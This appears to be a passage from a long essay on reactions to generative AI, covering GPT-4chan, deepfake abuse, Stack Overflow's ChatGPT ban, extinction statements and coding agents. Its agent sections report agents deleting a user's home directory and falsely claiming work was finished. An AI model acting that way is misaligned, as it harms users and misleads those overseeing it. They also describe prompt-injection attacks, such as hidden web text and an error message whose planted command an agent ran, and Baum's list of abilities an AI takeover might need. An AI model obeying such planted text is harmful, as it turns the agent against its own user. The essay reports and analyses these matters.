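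### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, between the two image releases, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a text model based on GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model. He had trained it further on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism, and then let it post on the same board. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that it made more than 30,000 anonymous posts before he switched it off. Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser.

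Kilcher announced the model on r/MachineLearning as ykilcher42, in *This is the worst AI ever*. Most commenters were amused. One typed "hi", got a racist rant in reply and joked that Kilcher had solved 4chan, in a comment that received 318 points. Another joked about laboratories that withhold models for fear of toxic output. A comment that the model could easily shift political discourse received 19 points, and a reply that bots had been doing this on Reddit for years received 46. A more serious discussion followed when someone asked for evidence of the claim about bots, but it was a small part of the thread.

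Other researchers were much angrier. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote a public condemnation that hundreds of people signed. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI researcher in Australia, said no ethics board would have approved an experiment on 4chan's users without their consent. A graduate student tried the model on harmless tweets, and its first replies included a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Kilcher called the project a prank and said he saw no evidence that it had hurt anyone. The model might have been legitimately useful for research on detecting hate speech, but such research would not have required releasing a bot on unsuspecting people.

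Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but suggested the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser version. The staff later blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool". By then a member of r/MachineLearning had reposted the weights elsewhere, so after the block the model was harder to find but still available.

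Gorwa and Veale explain why such decisions are difficult. A site can judge a model by what its developer intended, by what people have already done with it, or by what they are likely to do. Intentions are the easiest to check because developers often state them, and Kilcher's video title left little doubt about his. But a general image model is not built with bad intentions, and its likely uses take far more effort to assess. Hugging Face's first policy, in August 2022, set no clear standard for models. In June 2023 it adopted one list of restricted content that applied to everything on the site and included sexual content made without the consent of the people shown.

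### Licences that forbid harmful uses

The volunteers who wrote face-swapping software had thought their open-source licence left them no say over how people used it. Stability AI instead released Stable Diffusion under a version of OpenRAIL, a family of licences that let anyone use and modify a model but list forbidden purposes. For example, anyone who uses the model to predict criminality, or to make realistic pictures of people without disclosing that they are artificial, loses the right to use it. Between late September 2022 and the end of January 2023, the share of models on Hugging Face with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54% to 9.81%.

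Open-source traditionalists object that software with forbidden uses is not open source, since the usual definition requires a licence to allow every purpose. The restrictions are also hard to enforce in practice. The model's owner has to learn about the misuse, identify the person and be willing to sue, so someone making abusive pictures at home is unlikely to be caught. Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept the terms and give contact details before downloading. This strengthens the contract but doesn't bind anyone who gets the file from a friend.

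The terms can also be vague. Those for one large language model from Abu Dhabi banned harming "living beings in any way", which, read literally, rules out advice on killing weeds. Restrictions can suppress legitimate uses too. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing, because the underlying software's licence prohibited political activities. Gorwa and Veale note that many countries would treat such a model as lawful satire. Similar programs stayed up on GitHub despite a Chinese request in 2021 to remove them.

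These licences may still deter companies, which have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them. They are not universal, even among the people who first used them. Willison noted in *25 posts tagged “stable-diffusion”* that a laboratory formed by Stable Diffusion's creators released an image model in January 2026 under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses.

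### Fake politicians and sexual images since 2022

Faking political images became easy, as people had feared. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, and they spread widely even though he had said they were fake. It is less clear whether such pictures have changed elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024, but Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates.

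The worry about sexual images proved much more accurate. In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University reported that LAION's largest dataset linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the next year, but models trained on the original were already in use. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

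Much of the abuse of adults came from software older than Stable Diffusion. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe about 200 services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, many of them based on open-source programs of the kind that r/deepfakes made popular. They also cite a count of more than 1,700 paid creators. Users of these services supply a photograph and no written prompt, so the prompt filters that OpenAI relied on have nothing to check. Ding and Suresh argue that labels don't solve the problem either, because many of these pictures already carry a watermark or look obviously fake, and the harm, as with the earlier face-swapped videos, doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

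They add that methods for blocking sexual images of children work poorly on sexual images of adults. Any sexual picture of a child is illegal, so police and charities can keep databases of known images for software to match. The legality of a sexual picture of an adult depends on consent, which software cannot detect from the picture.

Open image models added to the abuse. In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making image generators depict a particular real person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of the add-ons, 96% depicted women, and many were explicitly intended for making sexual images. Civitai, the main site for sharing such files, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies.

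Models kept on a company's servers could still be abused when the company allowed it. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it often complied in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January 2026 X first limited image editing to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reporters still found ways round the limits, but X could apply them to every Grok user at once.

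## Late 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and talk of extinction

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI launched it. Programmers there worried about wrong answers to coding questions. By the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. LessWrong members had discussed that risk for years, but in the same months their posts seemed to shift towards the misuse of chat assistants.

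### Plausible answers on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers because they thought it was right too rarely, which made its answers harmful to people looking for correct ones, according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. They said the primary problem was that the wrong answers tended to "look like they might be good" and were "very easy to produce", as quoted in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*.

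The second reason explains why they banned the tool instead of removing only the bad answers. Members earn reputation points when others vote for their answers, so a newcomer could paste questions into ChatGPT and post the results for points. A volunteer who knew the subject then had to read each one closely to find the mistake. If copying an answer takes one minute and checking it takes ten, one member can post answers as fast as ten volunteers can check them. Moderators reported thousands of such answers within days.

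A Hacker News user had predicted such a flood in 2019. But the people responsible on Stack Overflow were mostly ordinary members rather than spammers or propagandists. They wanted points and may have thought they were helping.

Later research supported both of the moderators' reasons for the ban. Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University asked ChatGPT 517 Stack Overflow questions and found mistakes in 52% of its answers. People who compared its answers with human ones overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time. Models have become far more accurate since, so the first reason is weaker now than in 2022. The AI research conference ICML adopted a similar rule in January 2023, barring papers that contained text generated by a language model, except as part of an experiment. Authors could still use one to polish their own writing.

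### The moderators' strike

In late May 2023 the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites told moderators to stop suspending people for posting suspected AI answers. It argued that AI detectors were unreliable and might wrongly flag human writing as much as 30% of the time. OpenAI's trouble with its own detectors had shown that this was a serious objection. But moderators said they relied mainly on other signs, and the new policy kept them from removing almost any AI answers, however they had identified them. The private instructions also differed from the version the company published.

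Moderators went on strike on 5 June. By 9 June their open letter had well over 1,100 signatures, including more than 100 of the network's 538 elected moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). One organiser said that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more. On 2 August the two sides reached an agreement that gave the community a larger say in policy.

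Striking was a much bigger sacrifice than complaining on a forum, but the strike was only partly a protest about AI. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages about it and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and staff for *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025). Many traced their distrust to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning. A former moderator doubted that the same AI problem would have caused a strike in 2015. Some interviewees came through a chat server the strikers had set up, so the company's side is probably underrepresented. However, the strikers themselves denied acting from "a general hatred towards AI".

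Stack Overflow contributors' other complaints about AI included the company's pause on free bulk copies of the site's content, which they feared was permanent. Much like the programmers who opposed Copilot, they objected that AI companies were training on their answers without the credit their licence required. One interviewee expected people to post AI output back onto the sites that AI learns from, making both the sites and the AI worse. When Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted their answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training data, and the company suspended them, according to a news report quoted in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*.

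Some contributors moved to Codidact, a non-profit alternative, but it stayed small. One of them told Wu and colleagues, "Communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Wu and colleagues also cite an estimate that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, particularly among new users. The ban could not prevent this, because people who asked ChatGPT their questions no longer needed the site.

### The pause letter

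The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public a week later. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", publicly and in a way that others could verify. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that the laboratories followed them. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

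The letter's signers asked whether to let machines spread propaganda, to automate even fulfilling jobs, to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of civilisation. They said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at launch, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Connor Leahy, who had once planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2, signed as head of the AI company Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, was the most prominent researcher to sign. The total eventually reached 31,810. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the early list included false entries for Xi Jinping and for Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and that the organisers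 then began verifying new names.

The letter was so broad that a signature does not show which harm the signer feared. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed early signers and found that many neither expected a pause nor worried much about extinction. Some mainly wanted to slow the competition between companies. Press coverage that treated every signer as a believer in an AI apocalypse was therefore misleading.

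The letter's first reference was to "Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, its authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking AI-made media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed present harms on "the acts of people and corporations" in the summary of their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They thought talk of powerful digital minds took attention away from the companies that build and sell the systems.

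Margaret Mitchell raised a more practical objection, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing went into training it, so an inspector would have had no agreed threshold to enforce. Mitchell also thought the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and Musk was setting up his own AI company, xAI, the month he signed.

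No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail.

### Insiders who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, did not sign the pause letter because he thought other countries would carry on if American researchers stopped. But on 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

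Hinton's reasons were partly technical. He had long assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. After seeing what the newest language models could do, he began to suspect they already learned in a better way than the brain does. GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, although he thought it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Thousands of copies of a model can also learn from different data and share what they learn by combining their weights, while people have to teach one another slowly in words.

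This argument was about how capable AI could become, and how soon. It did not show that a more intelligent system would try to take control. For that, Hinton relied on an argument much like Bostrom's about seeking power. But people took his change of mind seriously because he had spent decades working on the technology and had little to gain from criticising it.

GPT-4 also unsettled people who had expected something like it. Jeremy Howard, who had estimated the cost of copying GPT-2, describes in *What on earth is going on with AI?* how GPT-4's release spoiled a family holiday on an Australian island. He had predicted in 2014 that neural networks would overtake people at many mental tasks, and his wife reminded him that they had been warning students about disinformation and concentrated power for years, but using the model made it all "a whole lot more real". He then spent two months asking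 54 experts what was going on and what to do about it, and nearly all said they had no idea.

Others took longer to become worried, including Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who measured how often Stable Diffusion copies its training images. He wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, and addressed it to the person he had been five years earlier, who wasn't worried. Since then he had become more optimistic about what the models could do and correspondingly less optimistic about their effect on society.

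### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, according to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion.

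Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed the extinction statement. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had presented the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, also signed, as did Ian Goodfellow, who had invented the GAN nine years earlier without mentioning any social harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The organisers had checked each signature by email or personal contact, unlike the early signatures on the pause letter.

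The statement is clearer evidence of a worry about extinction than the pause letter, because it mentioned no other harm from AI. It is weaker evidence of willingness to act, because Altman could sign it and go on training models; signing committed him to nothing specific. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of opinions that people can hold in public without seeming eccentric. The statement seems to have succeeded at that, since by November the British government was hosting a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced AI.

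Sceptics suspected that companies were exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, finds this plausible but points out that corporations have usually played down the risks of their products to avoid regulation. The suspicion also doesn't explain why Hinton signed, since he had already left his employer.

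Baum also asked whether the language models of the time could take over the world. He listed six abilities that earlier writers thought a takeover might require:

- increasing its own intelligence
- planning strategically
- manipulating people
- hacking
- developing new technology
- earning money or running parts of the economy

A seventh characteristic was having dangerous goals. In Baum's simplified model, the risk is the probability that an AI system's six abilities would let it take over, multiplied by the probability that its goals would lead it to do so with catastrophic results. He did not estimate either probability, but judged that existing models fell well short of what a takeover would need. He advised governments to watch for changes and to be ready to act more aggressively. Models have since improved greatly at several of these abilities, including hacking and research, so his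 2024 reassurance does not apply to 2026.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics thought the extinction warnings did damage even if the signers were sincere. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs risks, quotes this and disputes it. Mitchell had told Reuters that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege some people did not have. Asked about Gebru's earlier warnings, Hinton told CNN that they were less serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Critics like Gebru and Mitchell must have seen his answer as an example of the neglect of present harms they were describing.

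The argument depends on people having a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about biased decisions or fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Each participant read five items about extinction, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

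Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they considered more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so about three would pass the usual significance threshold by luck even if no headline had any effect. After correction for this, the result fell just short of it (p = 0.051), and in the larger third experiment the change was 0.11 points in the other direction.

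*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats the study as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public care less about present harms. But survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, while parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. The critics were at least as worried about distracting parliaments and funders, which the experiments did not test.

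Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action either, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have practical experience of the problem but may also be attached to their own solution.

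### What changed on LessWrong

LessWrong's users had long discussed extinction, but David Harket and fellow researchers found in *From Paperclips to Bombs* (2025) that the forum's emphasis shifted away from it after ChatGPT's release. They analysed 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before the release and the year after.

The team read a selection of posts closely and distinguished two ways of discussing risk. Posts about "abstract" risk drew on theory about future systems that pursue their own goals, such as a superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips because its makers asked for paperclips. Those about "tangible" risk started from what existing systems could do, usually when used by people who meant harm. According to one post, someone with a single graphics processor and less than $200 could remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2.

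The team then built a program to sort all the posts:

1. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk.
2. A language model converted the sentences and the posts into embeddings, as in BERTopic. The team split long posts into pieces and averaged the results.
3. For each kind of risk, the program scored a post as 0.7 × its similarity to the closest example + 0.3 × its average similarity to all 32.
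4. The higher score decided the category, and the difference between the scores showed how strongly the post leaned that way.

Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.50 to the closest tangible example and an average similarity of 0.30 to the tangible examples. Its tangible score is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.44. If the corresponding similarities for abstract risk are 0.45 and 0.20, its abstract score is 0.375, so the program labels the post tangible by a small margin. Most posts were similarly mixed.

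By this measure, tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. The team also compared how strongly posts leaned towards tangible risk, leaving out the 45% of posts about which the program was least confident. The effect size, which is the shift in the average post divided by the typical spread between posts, was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.29 for GPT-4. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from after ChatGPT's release would lean more towards tangible risk than a random earlier one about 61% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-4 and 50% if nothing had changed. By the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, the ChatGPT effect was small to medium, though the team calls it medium to large.

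### How far to trust the LessWrong result

Three people read 40 of the posts and agreed on labels after discussion. The program's labels matched theirs on 34 posts, or 85%. With so few posts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Random mistakes would mostly make a real shift look smaller and would be unlikely to create a false one. Mistakes that became more common after ChatGPT's release would be a bigger problem, and 40 posts are too few to rule them out.

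Such mistakes are plausible because at least one of the example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT by name. A post about a future takeover might have scored as more tangible just because it used ChatGPT as an illustration, which no post could do before ChatGPT existed. Some of the measured shift may therefore be a change in vocabulary.

The study also lacks a comparison forum, so it is hard to tell whether a change in 2023 was particular to LessWrong or part of a general change in how people wrote about AI. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of Stack Overflow's ban, used Reddit as a comparison so that a change affecting both sites would not be mistaken for a result of the ban. GPT-4 also came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT, so posts from after March 2023 count as "after" in both comparisons, and the two effects are not independent.

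The team concludes that most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, and that the forum therefore did not split into camps. It found that 94% did so when it included uncertain labels, but only 2.3% when it counted just the clearest posts. The higher figure is hard to believe. The team collected 901 posts by 454 authors, about two each, so nearly every author would have needed to write one of each kind. The study does not establish whether regular members changed their emphasis or newcomers brought a different one.

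Finally, the team used "tangible" mostly to mean misuse, not the bias, copyright and lost jobs that dominated discussion elsewhere. The result is therefore not evidence that LessWrong adopted the concerns of Gebru and her co-authors.

### Why the two movements are compatible

LessWrong, the forum best known for fearing extinction, turned towards current systems just as eminent researchers began warning of extinction. This contrast arises partly because the study measured shares of posts. LessWrong probably talked about extinction more than ever in 2023, while its discussion of misuse grew faster. The study's statistics fit a split of roughly 280 posts before ChatGPT and 600 after, in which case abstract posts rose from about 200 to about 365 even as their share fell. The reverse split would fit almost as well, but the team noticed that the main abstract topic surged after the release.

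The two groups also learned different things from the same releases. LessWrong members already had the argument that AI could cause extinction, and now they had a real system and could test how easily it gave dangerous advice. Hinton and others already knew how the systems worked but had thought the danger was decades away. After GPT-4, they had reason to expect it sooner, and they could take the argument for why it mattered from people who had already worked it out. The pause letter cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and several later papers on AI that seeks power.

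In the wider profession, willingness to speak may have changed more than belief. In a survey published years before ChatGPT, machine-learning researchers already gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2023 statement made it easier to talk about that risk in public, but most AI researchers did not sign it.

The study's categories exaggerate the contrast. A LessWrong member looking back on a 2017 discussion recalled asking for examples of how AI could be dangerous and not liking any of them much. The member later found it quite plausible that somebody would ask a language model how to kill everyone and get instructions for starting a pandemic. The study's definitions would class this as a tangible risk, since it involves a person misusing an existing kind of system, but it is also a fear of extinction.

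## 2024 to 2026: coding agents, security and developers' own jobs

In 2023 most people who used a chat assistant for programming copied its code into their project and ran it themselves, so they had a chance to notice mistakes first. A coding agent adds and runs the code itself, so an error or a planted instruction can take effect before anyone sees it. Agents also arrived when most programmers already used AI. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Many worries from these years are therefore complaints about something that had already gone wrong.

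### Bug reports about AI in VS Code

Users of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, report faults and request features in a public issue tracker on GitHub. For *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) collected 43,806 issues from January 2021 to 9 June 2026 that contained words such as "Copilot" or "Claude". Many had little to do with AI. "Cursor", for example, is the name of an AI coding tool but also an ordinary part of any editor. The team labelled 300 issues by hand, trained a program on them to recognise the relevant ones, and kept 25,227.

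The number of issues matching the keywords rose from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, as Microsoft built agents into the editor. Early issues were mostly about code completion, and later ones were more often about managing agents and connecting them to other software.

The figures on people's worries come from only 169 relevant issues in the hand-labelled sample. Almost half (49.1%) were about faults, such as an agent that failed to run or a chat that stopped responding. Another 20.7% were about productivity, which included tool setup and billing disputes. Hallucination, where a model makes something up, accounted for four issues (2.4%), and licensing for one (0.6%). Security accounted for 8.9%, but the researchers counted sign-in problems as security, so that figure overstates how many people feared an attack.

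One person assigned the labels with help from an AI system, then relabelled the 300 issues without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched 81% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between faults and licensing is far too large to be explained by inconsistent labelling.

The issue tracker is not evidence that programmers had stopped caring about licences. People report bugs there whatever else they fear, because the maintainers can fix a frozen chat window but cannot settle a copyright dispute. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey*, 33,701 people answered the question "Which AI ethical responsibilities are most important to you?", which allowed several answers. Of these, 79.4% chose misinformation and 64.7% chose missing or incorrect attribution of sources. Some issues in the tracker were also practical versions of a larger worry, such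 as those about whether an agent may run commands without asking first and about sandboxing, which means confining the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer.

### Fewer predictions and more complaints on r/ChatGPT

Dai and colleagues used a language model to label each r/ChatGPT post by topic, then compared the topics' shares over three years. Most people who post on the subreddit are users rather than technologists.

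| Topic | January 2023 | November 2025 | Second share ÷ first | Published multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Ethics, law and copyright | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Privacy | 0.8% | 2.6% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Anger at product updates | 2.4% | 7.8% | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Posts about copyright became rarer even as lawsuits over it multiplied, so a falling share of posts doesn't mean a dispute is over. The growth in privacy posts probably reflects what people were telling ChatGPT, since posts about using it for therapy were about twice as likely as the average post to mention privacy. The share of the forum's posts about AI's social impacts and risks barely changed, going from 4.5% to 4.4%.

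The last two columns differ because Dai and colleagues calculated the multiplier from a straight line fitted to the daily figures for the whole period, not from the two monthly shares. They divided the line's height at the end by its height at the start. Suppose a topic takes up 1% of posts in the first of five months and 3% in each of the other four. Dividing the last share by the first gives 3. But the best-fitting line rises from 1.8% to 3.4%, a multiplier of only 1.9, because the low first month has little influence on it. If a topic peaked early, the team started the line at the peak, and if it peaked late, they ended the line there.

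Posts sharing prompts to get round ChatGPT's restrictions still made up 0.4% of posts in November 2025, but their multiplier is 0.00 because the fitted line had reached zero. The multiplier describes steady trends better than the raw ratio does, but it describes sudden changes less well.

Anger at updates came in bursts. In the week after GPT-5's release in August 2025, 12.2% of posts expressed frustration with or hatred of a version of the product. The long-run rise in such posts is statistically significant by the usual test, but not by the stricter one the team applied because it was testing 86 topics at once. The rise in privacy posts is significant even by the stricter test.

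### Reports of agents out of control

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms across Reddit. The team, most of whom work at Google, used a Gemini model to search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026. It kept about 575,000 that seemed to describe a harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories, divided into 47 narrower ones. A post could belong to more than one.

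User frustration was the largest category, at 45% of posts, followed by hallucinations and other inaccuracies at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. Copyright and other creative-labour harms made up under 2%. Most of the people posting were not technologists either. Gig workers wrote about 34,000 posts complaining about the algorithms that set their pay and assign their jobs, nearly four times the 8,933 posts about runaway agents.

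Posts about agents' privacy and security failures rose steeply in early 2026, both in number and as a share of all posts about harms. The rise coincided with the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and with a feature that let Anthropic's Claude operate a user's computer. One person came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. An agent repeatedly told another person that a system was "fully set up" when the agent had never built part of it. Rowe and colleagues conclude that users worried both about what agents could do and about whether they could tell what an agent had already done.

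The increase is probably real, but the team's choice of forums may exaggerate it. The team picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, at the end of the period. This favours forums where complaints had recently grown, and would leave out a forum that had many in early 2025 but few by mid-2026. Two researchers also checked 50 of the posts that the filter had kept, and found that only 70% described harm from AI.

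The team excluded hypothetical harms unless the poster was clearly distressed about them, so the study records people's experiences better than their fears. For example, the team would not have counted a security engineer's calm warning about next year's agents.

### Text that an agent mistakes for orders

One Reddit user described a coding agent that hit an error while installing software. The error message contained a command planted by an attacker. The agent ran the command to fix the error, which gave the attacker access to the computer.

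In prompt injection, an agent reads text written by a stranger and treats it as an instruction from its user. In a harmless example from 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan hid a line of white text on his home page asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to include the word "cow" in its output. He had forgotten about it when he asked GPT-4, connected to the web, to tell him about himself, and the word appeared in his biography. The trick works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but they can't guarantee that the model will ignore them.

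The weakness that harmlessly led a chatbot to mention a cow could expose private messages if an agent can read email, because a hidden line might tell the agent to forward them to a stranger. Willison, the programmer who had enjoyed DALL-E 2, later identified the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft but also makes the agent much less useful.

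Programmers saw the problem early because they had met a similar one before. In an SQL injection attack, known since the 1990s, someone types a database command into a web form field meant for something like a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. In September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a user's text could make GPT-3 ignore its instructions. Willison named the attack prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection. Because the weakness already existed, programmers could predict the danger before agents were capable enough for it to have consequences.

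Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection might never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

Ordinary users seldom wrote about prompt injection or jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). Rowe and colleagues assigned 3,493 posts, or 0.6%, to the two combined. Victims may not realise why an agent misbehaved, so this count is a poor measure of how often the attacks succeed. Developers were more alert. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 81% of those asked about agents were concerned about data security and privacy, months before complaints rose on Reddit.

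### Why developers trusted AI less as they used it more

In 2024 Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their development work. Of 37,302 respondents, 43% trusted it at least somewhat and about 30% distrusted it. Among professionals, 45% said the tools handled complex tasks badly or very badly.

A year later, 33% trusted AI's accuracy and 46% distrusted it. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) says the 46% "no longer trust" it, but the survey did not follow the same people from one year to the next, so it doesn't show whether they had trusted it before.

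The comparison may also exaggerate the fall in trust. In 2024 Stack Overflow evidently asked only users of AI tools whether they trusted them, since about 37,600 people said they used the tools and almost exactly that many answered the question about trust. In 2025 it seems to have asked non-users too, who made up about 21% of respondents and have more reason to be distrustful. If four in five non-users distrusted AI, distrust among users would have been about 37%, still a rise from 2024 but a smaller one than in the headline figures.

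In 2025, developers complained most about AI answers that were nearly correct. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), which counts 49,009 responses in total, describes code that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes the programmer's time. Two-thirds of developers named "almost right" solutions as a frustration. Stack Overflow's moderators had objected to ChatGPT's answers for the same reason in 2022, but by 2025 the person checking the code was often the one who had asked for it.

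Developers are not always good judges of whether AI tools help them. In an experiment in early 2025, the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may not hold in 2026, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason for caution about any survey that relies on people's estimates of their own productivity.

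Distrust of AI was still common in 2026, at least for learning. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reported a smaller survey in which lack of trust in the results was the top barrier to learning with AI, cited by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. The gap may exist because practice builds confidence, or because people who distrust the tools use them less. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in this finding, since it sells its archive of human answers to AI companies as a way to make their models more trustworthy.

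### Developers' own jobs

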